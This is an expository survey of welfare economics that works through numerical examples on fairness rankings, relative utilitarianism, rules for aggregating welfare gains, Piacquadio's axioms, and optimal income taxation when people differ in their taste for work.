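So far we have used maximin or leximin without explaining why. We could also add up the square roots of the scores, which would give some extra weight to people with low scores but still let large gains to others outweigh a small loss to them. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that a few mild-looking conditions rule this out:

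- Pareto indifference.
- Hansson's weaker independence condition.
- The transfer principle, applied only between people with the same preferences.

Someone who cares only a little about inequality can accept the last of these, because nothing is lost in the transfer. But together they imply that even a tiny gain to the worse-off of two people with the same tastes can justify any loss to the other, as long as the other remains better off.

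Suppose Rita and Paul each value a kilo of rice as much as a kilo of beans. Rita has 100 kilos of beans and Paul has 20. We want to know whether it would be at least as good if Rita had 70 kilos and Paul had 24, so that she loses 30 kilos and he gains only 4.

Under Hansson's condition, the answer can depend only on Rita's indifference curves at 100 and 70 kilos and Paul's at 20 and 24, so we can change their other curves without changing the answer. Suppose that both still find 100 kilos of beans as good as 100 of rice, and 70 of beans as good as 70 of rice, but find 98 of beans only as good as 72 of rice. These tastes are odd but consistent.

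1. Rita gives Paul two kilos of beans, which leaves her with 98 and him with 22. By the transfer principle, this is at least as good as before.
2. We replace Rita's 98 kilos of beans with 72 kilos of rice, and Paul's 22 kilos of beans with 22 of rice. Neither of them minds, so by Pareto indifference this is equally good.
3. Rita gives Paul two kilos of rice, which leaves her with 70 and him with 24. This is again at least as good.

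So with the imagined tastes, 70 and 24 is at least as good as 100 and 20, and by Hansson's condition the same must be true with their real tastes. Rita gave away only four kilos and lost the rest in an exchange she didn't mind. By changing the imagined curves, we can make her loss larger and Paul's gain smaller. Fleurbaey's version of the proof uses bundles with some of every good, and adds a condition that scaling everyone's bundles and preferences up or down together doesn't affect the ranking. This lets him shrink the imagined bundles until the stock is large enough for them.

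### Can we avoid absolute priority?

Adler questions the independence condition. He favours comparable utilities, and with these, how much better one indifference curve is than another might depend on the curves in between. With Rita's real tastes, it takes 15 separate losses of two kilos to go from 100 to 70, while with her imagined tastes, two such losses and an exchange are enough. Someone with a real measure of well-being could reasonably say that the same fall is worse for Rita with her real tastes.

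But Fleurbaey and Maniquet have another proof, which replaces independence with separability, the condition that people unaffected by a change have no influence on how we judge it, whatever they own or prefer. Adler thinks separability is harder to dispute. The proof also extends the transfer principle to people with different tastes, as long as the receiver's indifference curve after the transfer lies entirely below the giver's.

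To see how a bystander can produce absolute priority, suppose the bystander, Tess, has 35 kilos of beans. She finds 35 kilos of beans as good as 38 of rice, and 65 of beans as good as 40 of rice, so 30 more kilos of beans do her as much good as two more of rice. Rita gives her 30 kilos of beans and keeps 70. We then replace Tess's 65 kilos of beans with 40 of rice, and Paul's 20 kilos of beans with 20 of rice. Tess gives Paul two kilos of rice. Rita has lost 30 kilos and Paul has gained two, while Tess is as well off as she was at the start. Separability therefore implies that the new outcome is at least as good as the original one, whoever the bystander is.

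Someone who agrees with Adler can reject the gift from Rita to Tess because Tess benefits very little from the beans, even though the transfer is fair when measured in kilos. That person would have to replace the principle about transfers of goods with one about transfers of utility, which requires comparable utilities. Fleurbaey and Maniquet think these are so difficult to construct, and require so much information, that absolute priority is the only simple approach.

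They also point out that absolute priority is compatible with many ways of identifying the worst-off, so even free-market libertarians can find a version they like. The method therefore isn't only for radicals, but this flexibility doesn't help Rita. She and Paul have the same tastes, so Paul is worse off by any measure that respects their preferences, and she may still have to lose 30 kilos so that he can gain two. In *Fairness and Well-Being*, Maniquet (2015) separates how to measure well-being from how to combine it, and concludes that maximin can be avoided after all.

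### What should the reference bundle be?

In the equal-fraction ranking, Fleurbaey and Maniquet use the society's whole stock of goods as the reference. Only the proportions of the goods matter, so doubling the stock of every good doesn't change the ranking. For all four of Ann and Bob's allocations to be possible, the stock must contain at least 47 kilos of rice and 44 of beans. If it contains exactly those amounts, the order is R, Q, P, S.

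Suppose officials discover another 47 kilos of rice but cannot distribute it. The stock now contains 94 kilos of rice and 44 of beans, and the order becomes P, S, R, Q, even though neither people's tastes nor the allocations we are comparing have changed.

Adler objects to this kind of dependence because he thinks we should decide which outcomes are better before considering which are possible. He adds that the stock isn't actually available for redistribution. If it were, a planner who respects the Pareto principle would choose an efficient allocation and wouldn't need to rank the inefficient ones. She needs the full ranking only because of obstacles such as administrative costs and politics, which also prevent her from handing out the whole stock.

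We could instead use the same reference bundle in every society, but then an equal split may not be among the best allocations even when it is efficient. Suppose there are ten kilos of rice and ten of beans. Iris eats the two only in equal amounts, and Max cares only about the total weight. Giving each of them five kilos of both is efficient. But if the reference is always two kilos of rice to one of beans, Iris scores 5 and Max 3⅓, and the best allocation gives her only four kilos of each good and him six. Fleurbaey and Maniquet think that an equal split should be among the best allocations whenever it is efficient, and they prove that no ranking can guarantee this if it respects unanimous preferences and does not depend on the stock.

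Adler replies that Iris and Max have different tastes, so equal bundles may not make them equally well off. This is a good reply if we have a separate measure of how well off they are. Without one, an equal split that nobody can improve on without hurting someone is about the clearest case of fairness there is, and it seems odd to take a kilo of each good from Iris because of a reference bundle that has nothing to do with her society. A resourcist may also find it natural that a fair share depends on the stock, since it has to be a share of something, but the warehouse is a problem because the rice in it can't be part of anybody's share.

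Maniquet's later work gives another way to think about choosing a reference bundle. Suppose someone eats rice and beans only in equal amounts and has 23 kilos of rice and four of beans. With (1, 1) as the reference, she scores 4, while Ann would score 16.7 with the same bundle and Bob 10.3. In general, nobody scores lower with a given bundle than a person who wants goods only in the reference proportions. Choosing a reference bundle therefore means deciding whose tastes count as making them worst off with the same goods. People can have reasons for that decision, but they can't derive it from anyone's preference ordering.

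### Felt satisfaction

The scores reflect how each person weighs one good against another, but they measure the result in goods, not in satisfaction. Two people with the same preferences and the same bundle therefore have the same score, even if one is cheerful and the other takes little pleasure in anything. Fleurbaey and Maniquet distinguish their approach from measures such as wealth and life expectancy, which ignore how people weigh goods, and from measures of happiness, which count only feelings.

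They have two reasons for ignoring satisfaction. The first is Robbins's point that people's choices don't show who is more satisfied. Second, they think that even if we knew who was more satisfied, redistributing resources until everyone reaches some level of satisfaction would be inconsistent with Rawls's division of responsibility. Arneson and Cohen would object that people don't choose to be gloomy.

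The theory can meet part of this objection. If the gloomy person would give up half her rice to feel better, we can treat good spirits as one of the goods, and her preferences will then show that she is badly off without them. *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* extends the approach to personal characteristics that can't be moved between people. But if the cheerful and the gloomy person would make the same trades, even for better spirits, their scores can't differ. A hedonist will think that the ranking leaves out what matters most, while Fleurbaey and Maniquet will say that any remaining difference in happiness is not society's concern.

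Desires that have adapted to hardship are more of a problem, because they can raise a person's score. Suppose a woman has nine kilos of rice and no beans, and values a kilo of beans as much as a kilo of rice. With (1, 1) as the reference, she scores 4.5. If she stops wanting beans after years without them, she scores 9 with the same rice, and her claim to more food becomes weaker. Maniquet would respect only preferences that are rational and well informed, but that condition doesn't obviously exclude hers, since she may know what beans taste like.

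## 1999 to 2026: new ways to put different tastes on one scale and sum them

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's rankings can require Rita to lose 30 kilos of beans so that Paul gains two, because the rankings give absolute priority to the worst-off. A rule that adds up people's scores could weigh her loss against his gain. But adding scores requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses, not only who is better off, so the scores need a common unit. Since the 1990s, several economists have tried to derive such a unit from people's own preferences.

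### Relative utilitarianism

One method rescales each person's utilities so that their least favourite option scores 0 and their favourite scores 1. An option's score is (u − min)/(max − min), where u is the person's utility for that option, and min and max are their lowest and highest utilities. We then add up everyone's scores for each option. The rescaling cancels out doubling Ann's utilities or adding 100 to them, but not squaring them, so the method starts from the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from choices between lotteries. A score of 0.8 then means that the person is indifferent between the option and a lottery with an 80% chance of their favourite and a 20% chance of their least favourite.

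According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, Arrow already knew of this rescaling and credited it to Kaplan. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that it follows from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions if society's ranking of lotteries, like each person's, satisfies the expected utility axioms. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's restatement, the conditions are:

- Strong Pareto: an option ranks higher than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.
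- Invariance: the zero and unit of each person's original utilities don't matter.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which person has which preferences.
- Consistency: if x ranks at least as high as y when Ann is indifferent between all options, it still does when she has preferences about other options but not between x and y.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: we can ignore an option if there is a lottery over the remaining options that everyone finds exactly as good.
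- A technical continuity condition.

Arrow's independence condition would make us ignore every option except the two we are comparing. Dhillon and Mertens chiefly remove its requirement that strength of preference make no difference. The quotation that opens their abstract explains that we can't tell whether Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x without knowing how they compare x and y with other options.

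### The case for equal ranges

Harsanyi's theorem allows any weights, and the weights may change whenever anybody's preferences change. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) work out which conditions make all the weights equal. They imagine a planner who raises Ann's chance of getting her favourite outcome instead of her worst by one percentage point. Under relative utilitarianism, the planner always considers the result equally good if Ben's chance of getting his favourite outcome instead of his worst falls by exactly one point.

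Börgers and Choo derive this answer from three conditions. First, the exchange rate between Ann and Ben must depend only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give Ann extra weight for having tastes that few others share. Second, the rate must not change when people change their minds only about redundant options, which rules out giving Ben less weight for having bad taste. Third, the planner must treat people symmetrically. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo find this reasonable, since there are probably many more possible income tax codes than American citizens. They claim only that a planner who satisfies the three conditions must be adding up rescaled utilities, not that a planner ought to satisfy them.

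Karni and Weymark make the ethical argument more directly in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). They measure how strongly Ann prefers one lottery to another by the difference between her scores for them. If Ann and Ben have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, impartiality requires society to be indifferent too. Suppose a change raises Ann's score by 0.2 and lowers Ben's by 0.2. By Harsanyi's theorem, the social value changes by 0.2a − 0.2b, where a and b are their weights. Impartiality requires this to be zero, so the weights are equal.

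The proof is short because the definition of strength already contains most of the conclusion. Someone who thinks Ann cares twice as much as Ben about everything would deny that their preferences are equally strong, and the proof gives her no reason to change her mind. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they treat people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on ethical principle, not scientific evidence. Relative utilitarians therefore answer Edgeworth by choosing to ignore differences in capacity. If Sen's disabled person and the pleasure-wizard can each get anything from 0 to 100 coins, their utilities of √m and 2√m both become √m/10, so each gets 50 coins.

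### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a restaurant, and each person's utilities are rescaled so that their favourite open restaurant scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. Ann's utilities for restaurants A, B and C are 10, 8 and 0, and Ben's are 4, 5 and 4.5. If only A and B are open, Ann's scores for them are 1 and 0 and Ben's are 0 and 1, so the totals tie at 1. If C is also open, Ann's score for B rises to 0.8, while Ben's scores for A and B stay the same. B now wins with 1.8, against 1 for A and 0.5 for C, although neither person's utilities have changed.

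Now let a fourth restaurant, D, open. Both of them rank it last, with a utility of −2.5 for Ann and −5 for Ben.

| Open restaurants | Ann's scores for A and B | Ben's scores for A and B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 0.84 | 0.9, 1 | 1.9 | 1.84 |

A wins because Ben's preference for B over A is tiny compared with his dislike of D. Arrow criticised the method because adding an option that everyone thinks is worst can change which option ranks first. Karni and Weymark describe a similar reversal when the new option is one person's favourite, and concede that it is arguably unsatisfactory.

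A defender can say that C and D are evidence of how much the choice matters to each person. With only A and B open, we know only which restaurant each person prefers. C shows that Ann's two points are a small part of what she cares about, and D shows the same about Ben's one point. This is a good reason to also consider options we can't choose, but it doesn't justify letting tonight's opening hours determine which evidence we use.

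d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's criticism loses its force if the set of options already includes the worst outcome each person can imagine. New restaurants then can't change anybody's range. But somebody has to decide how bad an imaginable outcome may be. If Ann has a horror of being buried alive, and we include it, all her other preferences shrink. A person with no such horror would then have more say about restaurants, which seems no fairer than before.

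### Rescaling by spread

A range depends only on a person's best and worst options, so *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the variance, which also reflects the options in between. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. It defends this as the most plausible way to give everybody "equal say".

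When A, B and C are all available, Ann's standard deviation is 4.32 and Ben's is 0.41. With A instead of B, Ann gains 2/4.32 = 0.46 and Ben loses 1/0.41 = 2.45, so B wins again.

The two methods can disagree when one person likes more of the options than another. Suppose a town can build a library, a pool or a park. Ann wants only the library and Ben wants only the pool, and each has a utility of 1 for what they want and 0 for anything else. The library and the pool tie under both methods. Then the town adds a fourth option, the same pool with green tiles, which Ben likes just as much. The library still ties with both pools under the range method, but it wins under the variance method. Ben's standard deviation rises to 0.5 while Ann's falls to 0.43, so if the town chooses the library instead of a pool, Ann gains 2.31 and Ben loses 2.

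If the new option were a different project that Ben also wanted, Ann might deserve some extra weight, since fewer options suit her. But adding an option that differs only in having green tiles shouldn't affect whether the town gets a library. To prevent that, we would have to say which options count as different and how much each one counts.

*intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post, checks whether such methods are indifferent to clones of this kind. It also considers another scale, which sets the gap between each person's best option and their average to 1. An earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, reports on a search with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill for a principled way to rescale each person's utilities, and says that the search failed in a certain sense. It adds that no method of this kind is independent of irrelevant alternatives or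 immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator. For example, if the options are A, B and C and Ann falsely claims to hate B as much as C, her score for B falls from 0.8 to 0, and A ties with B instead of losing.

### Real differences in intensity

If the restaurant utilities were already on a common scale, A would win by 14 to 13, because Ann gains more from A than Ben does from B. Both kinds of rescaling discard this information, so Ben, who hardly minds where he eats, counts as if the choice mattered as much to him as to Ann, who would hate C.

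We can reduce the problem by rescaling once over everything that could happen to Ann and Ben, instead of separately for each decision. Ben's preference between restaurants would then count for little if he cares more about his job. But if Ann feels everything more strongly than Ben, rescaling removes that difference whichever options we include. Anyone who thinks such differences are real and sometimes detectable will regard giving everyone the same range as a mistake. If we have only people's choices, though, we can't tell Ann from someone who has the same preferences but feels them half as strongly, and treating the two alike is at least a clear rule.

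The range doesn't have to run from best to worst. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the general method as giving a "good" option a utility of 1 and a "bad" one 0, usually the best and the worst. We could instead choose two points that don't depend on the menu, such as two standard baskets of goods. New restaurants would then not affect the result, but we would have to justify the baskets.

### Adding up percentage gains

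Macroeconomists often measure people's gains without a list of options. If a policy changes what Ann consumes, her welfare gain is the percentage by which we would have to increase everything in her old basket to make it as good as the new one. Robert Lucas used this definition in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. In *Aggregating Welfare Gains*, Eden (2020) asks how a government could combine these percentages.

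Eden assumes the Pareto principle and a weak form of anonymity, under which swapping the baskets of two people with the same preferences makes no difference. She adds a condition she calls Independence of Irrelevant Variations. Under this condition, whether a policy is an improvement may depend on what everyone has before and after it and on their welfare gains, but not on anything else about their preferences. The ethical reason for this is that a decision about a trade agreement shouldn't depend on what people think of some third policy. The practical reason is that welfare gains may be all that economists report.

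These conditions allow at most one rule. To see how they determine it, suppose again that Ann values x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans at 2x + y, and Bob values them at x + 2y. Ann has four kilos of each good and Bob has one kilo of each.

1. Ann finds her basket as good as six kilos of rice alone, and Bob finds his as good as three. By the Pareto principle, giving them the rice instead is equally good.
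2. We swap the rice, so that Ann has three kilos and Bob has six. If they had the same tastes, anonymity would make this equally good. The swap halves Ann's basket and doubles Bob's, so their welfare gains are −50% and +100% whatever their tastes are. By Eden's independence condition, the swap must be equally good with their actual tastes too.
3. Ann finds three kilos of rice as good as two kilos of each good, and Bob finds six kilos of rice as good as two kilos of each. By the Pareto principle, giving them those baskets is equally good.

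So four kilos of each for Ann and one for Bob is as good as two for both. In a move from the first to the second, Ann loses 50% and Bob gains 100%, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. In general, if each person i gains a proportion λᵢ, a policy is an improvement when the product of the terms (1 + λᵢ) is greater than 1, or equivalently when the sum of their logarithms is positive.

Eden proves that this is the only possible rule when everyone's preferences are homothetic, meaning that a person who finds two baskets equally good still finds them equally good when both are doubled. For Ann and Bob's four allocations, we multiply Ann's value by Bob's. R scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, P scores 56 × 44 = 2,464, Q scores 2,304 and S scores 2,268. We no longer need to choose a reference bundle, a choice that reversed the order in Fleurbaey and Maniquet's ranking. With homothetic tastes, changing the bundle would multiply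 all of Ann's values by one number and all of Bob's by another, which leaves the order the same.

The rule also works for incomes if we express each person's gain or loss as a share of their income. A policy that gives 10 coins to someone with 50 and costs someone with 100 the same amount passes the test, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which is more than 1. If the gain and loss are reversed, the policy fails, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. But a policy that doubles a millionaire's income passes even if someone with 50 coins loses 49% of theirs, because 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. This may seem too generous to millionaires, and the conditions don't allow the rule to be adjusted.

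### When no rule exists

Eden proves that no rule satisfies her conditions if we allow all continuous and increasing preferences. In the example, we went from Ann and Bob's unequal baskets to equal ones by way of rice. With less regular tastes, a different route from the same start could leave both with more than two kilos of each good. The two results would have to be equally good, although everyone prefers the larger baskets.

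To avoid this, it must be possible to write each person's utility as the sum of two parts. One depends on the size of the basket and is the same for everyone, and the other depends on the mix of goods and can differ between people. Homothetic preferences allow this, but they also imply that a person spends the same share of their budget on food however rich they are, which isn't realistic.

The rule also depends on how we measure gains. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow compared countries by asking what percentage change in consumption, with everything else fixed, would be as good as moving from one country to another. We could use a percentage change in leisure instead. Suppose Ann's utility is f(c) + g(l) and Ben's is f(c) + 2g(l), where c is consumption and l is leisure. If we measure gains in consumption, Eden's conditions tell us to add these utilities. If we measure them in leisure, we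 have to divide Ben's by 2 first. A policy that raises Ann's utility by 0.2 and lowers Ben's by 0.3 therefore lowers the total by 0.1 under the consumption measure but raises it by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 under the leisure measure.

Eden doesn't say which measure is right, and warns that an economist's choice of what to report can determine the decision. Dana and Terrence had the same problem with dollars and thousands of dollars because of an oversight, but here we have to decide whether someone who loves leisure should count for more or less.

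### Piacquadio's six conditions

Piacquadio starts from fairness between people instead of a measure of gains. His theorem covers at least three people, each of whom shares their tastes with somebody else, and assumes that a concave utility function can represent each person's preferences. Three of his conditions are standard: weak Pareto, continuity, and separability, which stops bystanders from influencing the ranking. The other three concern fairness:

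- Possibility of trade-offs: whatever bundle Ann has when everyone else has nothing, there is a bundle for Bob such that it would be equally good if he had it and everyone else had nothing.
- Non-discrimination: suppose again that only Ann has anything. Among the bundles she finds equally good, there must be at least one that society wouldn't rather replace with a smaller bundle for somebody else.
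- Equal-preference transfer: the transfer principle, applied only between people with the same preferences and only when part of the difference between their bundles moves from one to the other.

The standard conditions and the possibility of trade-offs imply that society must add up some utility function for each person. Non-discrimination then determines how to compare these functions. Suppose it is equally good if only Ann or only Bob has six kilos of rice and six of beans. We can collect all the bundles that neither Ann nor Bob prefers to this one. Ann's favourite bundle in this set is as good for her as six kilos of each, and the same is true for Bob. Larger starting bundles give larger sets. Piacquadio calls these opportunity sets. Two people are equally well off if each is as well off as they would be with their favourite bundle from the same set, and a person's well-being is the size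 of that set.

The earlier scores are special cases. If each opportunity set contains everything up to some multiple of a reference bundle, we get the scores based on fractions of a stock. If each set contains what a given budget can buy at fixed prices, we get money-metric utility, the smallest budget that would leave the person as well off as they are now.

### Making the indices summable

These numbers show who is better off, but adding them up can favour the rich. Suppose two people have worker B's tastes, with utility c^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where c is consumption in dollars and L is leisure, which can't exceed one unit. One has 64 dollars and a full unit of leisure, and the other has half as much of each. If leisure costs 27 dollars a unit, their money-metric utilities are 91 and 34, which add up to 125. Equalising their bundles gives each person 48 dollars and three-quarters of a unit of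 leisure. Each then has a money-metric utility of 54, so the sum falls to 108. The richer person started with the maximum leisure, so extra money would do little for her, but her money-metric utility would still rise by a dollar for each extra dollar.

The equal-preference transfer condition implies that this transfer can't make things worse. Piacquadio therefore applies to everyone's index an increasing function φ that makes each person's index a concave function of their bundle. Many functions would do this, and he uses the least concave one. In the example, φ turns 91 and 34 into 4 and 2, and 54 into 3, so the sum is 6 both before and after the transfer.

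Society can then add further aversion to inequality with another increasing, concave function, f, which gives f(φ(λ₁)) + … + f(φ(λₙ)), where λᵢ is the size of person i's opportunity set. Piacquadio proves that a ranking satisfies his six conditions exactly when it has this form. If preferences are homothetic and the opportunity sets all have the same shape, doubling a person's bundle doubles their index, φ(λᵢ).

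In Ann and Bob's allocations, we can treat each person as representing a group with the same tastes and the same food. The table shows several rules of this kind, using the reference bundles (1, 1) and (2, 1), where the first number is rice. Ranking by the product of the scores is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, and ranking by the lowest score is the limit as aversion to inequality grows.

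| Allocation | Sum, reference (1, 1) | Sum, reference (2, 1) | Product, reference (1, 1) | Lowest, reference (1, 1) | Lowest, reference (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 33.3 | 22.2 | 274 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Q | 32.0 | 21.6 | 256 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| R | 33.3 | 22.5 | 278 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| S | 32.0 | 21.3 | 252 | 14.0 | 10.5 |

Eden's rule therefore belongs to Piacquadio's family when tastes are homothetic. The reference bundle matters less here than it did for maximin. With the plain sum, changing it from (1, 1) to (2, 1) only breaks two ties, putting R just above P and Q just above S. With the product, the change doesn't affect the ranking. The reference bundle matters more as society becomes more averse to inequality, because the ranking then depends more on who counts as worst off.

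### What remains of utilitarianism

Piacquadio keeps the utilitarian idea that enough gains to some people can outweigh losses to others. Rita and Paul have the same simple tastes, so we can score each of them by their kilos of beans, u. If Rita goes from 100 to 70 and Paul from 20 to 22, both the plain sum and the sum of logarithms fall. The sum of −1/u rises slightly, but it would fall if Paul gained only one kilo. Society can therefore give Paul strong but not absolute priority.

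This is possible because φ depends on all of a person's indifference curves, including those far from what they have. In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's proof, we replaced some of Rita's curves with odd ones and assumed that this couldn't affect the judgement. Piacquadio rejects that assumption, as Adler did, but doesn't need Adler's comparable utilities. He also avoids the proof that uses a bystander, because he applies the transfer principle only to people with the same preferences.

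However, φ must be the same for everyone, so one group's tastes can affect how we measure another's well-being. In Piacquadio's economy of two workers, B's tastes require so much concavity that A's index becomes more concave than A's tastes alone would require. If people with B's tastes moved away, the trade-off between two remaining people with A's tastes could change. In 2014, Fleurbaey and Maniquet proposed rules that avoid this because they do not depend on who lives in the society. But Fleurbaey and Maniquet assume that the well-being measure is cardinal, whereas Piacquadio derives its cardinality from his axioms.

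He also leaves out differences in need and productivity, and doesn't say which opportunity sets to use. He thinks that, with suitable sets and goods, the formula could express the views of Rawls, Sen or Dworkin. His non-discrimination condition rules out some bias but leaves much room for disagreement. For example, in the equal-budget allocation, both workers have a money-metric utility of 27 if we measure it with leisure at 27 dollars a unit. If we use half that price, A scores 21.4 and B, who cares more about leisure, scores 17.0, so B counts as worse off. If we use double the price, A scores 34.0 and B scores 42.9, so A counts as worse off, although neither worker's bundle or tastes have changed.

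## 1971 to 2026: taxing people who differ in their taste for work

Governments have to compare people with different tastes whenever they set an income tax, because the tax office can't tell whether a low income comes from a low wage or from a preference for free time.

Suppose Eli earns $10 an hour and works 60 hours a week, while Nina earns $30 an hour and works 20. Both have an income of $600. Eli's preferences fit the utility function c − ℓ²/12 and Nina's fit c − ¾ℓ², where c is weekly consumption in dollars and ℓ is hours of work. The same number of hours is therefore nine times as great a burden for Nina as for Eli. If a tax takes 10% of their earnings, Eli cuts his hours to 54 and Nina cuts hers to 18, so both now earn $540 before tax. Someone who sees only their incomes can't tell which of them has the low wage, even from how those incomes respond to the tax.

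### What Mirrlees assumed

James Mirrlees founded the modern theory of income taxation in 1971 with a model in which people differ only in skill. The government wants to redistribute but can't observe skill, and highly skilled people can pass for less skilled ones by working less. The government therefore looks for the tax schedule that gives the highest social welfare after everyone has chosen how much to earn in response to it.

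In this model everyone has the same preferences between consumption and leisure. Mirrlees wrote of differences in tastes that "it is natural to assume them away", and *De Gustibus non est Taxandum* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2015) starts from that remark. Arthur Pigou had made the same assumption in 1928, although he admitted that, strictly, economists should allow for such differences.

Assuming that people have the same preferences settles who is better off. The person with the higher wage can earn any given income with less work, so a higher income indicates that someone is better off. Economists then only have to decide how much priority to give the worse off, as when money is the only good. But the model can't distinguish Eli from Nina, and treats them as two people with the same wage.

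### How much do tastes reduce redistribution?

Lockwood and Weinzierl keep most of Mirrlees's model but let people differ in both wage, w, and taste for consumption relative to leisure, θ. A person's choices depend only on the product n = w × θ, which they call the unified type. Eli's wage is a third of Nina's and his θ is three times hers, so they have the same n.

They then assume that society wants to help people with low wages, but not people who earn little because they like free time. In their main results, they weight each person's utility by w^(−η), where η measures aversion to inequality. With η = 1, an extra dollar for Eli counts three times as much as one for Nina. The weight doesn't depend on θ, a condition they call preference neutrality and base on Fleurbaey and Maniquet's work. Since the government can't tell Eli from Nina, it has to use the average weight of everyone with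 the same income.

Preference neutrality involves choosing a scale for each person's utility. If we multiply Eli's utility by nine, it becomes 9c − ¾ℓ², which describes the same preferences. On this scale, he dislikes work as much as Nina does but gets nine times as much utility from each dollar. With the same weights, his dollar would count 27 times as much as hers. Lockwood and Weinzierl rule this out by requiring that an extra dollar have the same social value for people with the same wage, whatever their tastes.

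Comparing two people with unified types of 10 and 40 shows how tastes affect the best tax. If both have a θ of 1, their wages are 10 and 40, and a dollar for the lower earner counts four times as much as one for the higher earner. If the higher earner has a θ of 2, her wage is 20 and the lower earner's dollar counts twice as much as hers. If she has a θ of ½, her wage is 80 and the lower earner's dollar counts eight times as much. Differences in taste therefore reduce redistribution if people with higher incomes tend to care more about consumption, and increase it if they tend to care less. Lockwood and Weinzierl prove this for a simple class of utility functions that includes Eli's and Nina's.

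They measure the effect with β, the covariance of ln θ and ln n divided by the variance of ln n. This is roughly the share of income variation that comes from tastes. If everyone has the same wage, β is 1 and the best tax rate is zero. The table shows their simulation using 2011 U.S. incomes and η = 1. The simulation assumes that people earn about 0.33% more when they can keep 1% more of each extra dollar.

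| | No taste differences (β = 0) | About a quarter of variation from tastes (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly net transfer to someone at the 10th percentile of income | $29,717 | $27,536 |
| Yearly net tax on someone at the 99th percentile | $144,250 | $134,601 |

Both amounts fall by about 7%. The tax on an extra dollar falls by 5.6 percentage points for people earning $50,000 and by 2.5 points for people earning $500,000. Attributing a quarter of income variation to tastes therefore removes much less than a quarter of the redistribution. The weights still fall steeply as earnings rise, since someone with twice another person's unified type now gets 59% of that person's weight instead of 50%.

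The value of 0.25 is only an illustration. To show that β might be measurable, Lockwood and Weinzierl used a survey from 2005 to 2007 that asked people how much they resembled someone who thinks it important to be rich and own expensive things. Among 13 rich countries, those where this attitude rises more steeply with income redistribute somewhat less, but the relationship is only marginally significant. They add that low redistribution might shape people's tastes. The survey question is also a rough measure of θ, because someone can value expensive things and still dislike working long hours.

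### Choosing the weights directly

*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva 2013; journal version 2016) lets economists choose welfare weights without deriving them from a social welfare function. A person's weight is the value society places on giving them one more dollar. A small reform that leaves tax revenue unchanged is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. For example, if Eli has a weight of 1.5 and a surgeon has a weight of 0.5, such a reform is desirable if it gains Eli $100 and costs the surgeon $120, because the weighted gain is 150 and the weighted loss is 60.

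These weights can depend on facts that don't affect anyone's utility, such as family background, and can leave out facts that do. For example, society can give Nina extra weight if she works short hours because she is ill, but ignore her preference if she simply prefers free time.

The usual tax formulas still apply. The best flat tax rate is (1 − ḡ)/(1 − ḡ + e), where e is the percentage by which total income rises when people keep 1% more of each dollar, and ḡ is the average weight when people count in proportion to their income, divided by the ordinary average. If e is one third and ḡ is 0.6, the best rate is 55%. Someone who thinks tastes explain more of the variation in income will give high earners more weight. If this raises ḡ to 0.8, the best rate falls to 38%.

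Saez and Stantcheva also work out the weights that lead to one of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's proposals for a fair income tax. All the weight goes to the people with the lowest wage who receive the smallest net transfer. Suppose someone on the lowest wage earns $20,000 a year by working full time. Everyone who earns between nothing and $20,000 gets the same payment. People with the lowest wage may have any income in this range, so a larger payment at one income would favour one taste for work over another. The government sets taxes on higher incomes to make the payment as large as possible.

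### Improvements that go in a circle

Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that economists can use their method to evaluate only small changes to an existing tax system and cannot, in general, use it to compare very different systems. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that the evaluations of small changes can contradict one another.

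Suppose we think people who pay more tax deserve more consideration, so we set each person's weight equal to their tax in thousands of dollars. Ann pays $4,000 and Ben pays $6,000.

1. We raise Ann's tax by $100 and cut Ben's by $100. Ben has the higher weight, so this is an improvement.
2. We give Ann a lower tax rate and a higher fixed charge. She works more and now pays about $8,000, but is exactly as well off as before. We make the opposite change for a third taxpayer, so revenue stays the same. Nobody gains or loses, so this is equally good.
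3. We cut Ann's tax by $100 and raise Ben's by $100. Ann now has the higher weight, so this is an improvement.
4. We reverse the second step. Again nobody gains or loses, so this is equally good.

After two improvements and two neutral changes, we are back where we started. We can also divide each step into many tiny reforms, so a government that makes only small changes can still go round in a circle.

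Sher proves that a cycle of this kind exists unless the weights come from adding up some function of each person's utility, Fᵢ(Uᵢ). The function may differ between people, so weights can depend on wages and ignore tastes, as Lockwood and Weinzierl's do. But a weight can't depend on something that changes while the person stays equally well off, as Ann's tax did. This excludes weights based on taxes paid and weights that favour everyone whose consumption is below a poverty line.

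### Fairness gaps

Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys (2023), in *Fairness gaps for earnings tax design*, avoid such cycles with a complete ranking. They measure well-being by a version of money-metric utility, which is the smallest unearned income that would leave a person as well off as now if they could work as much as they liked at their own wage, untaxed. A person's fairness gap is this income minus what it would be in a fair society. Social welfare is the average of φ(gap), where φ is increasing and concave, so the people furthest below their fair level get priority but not absolute priority.

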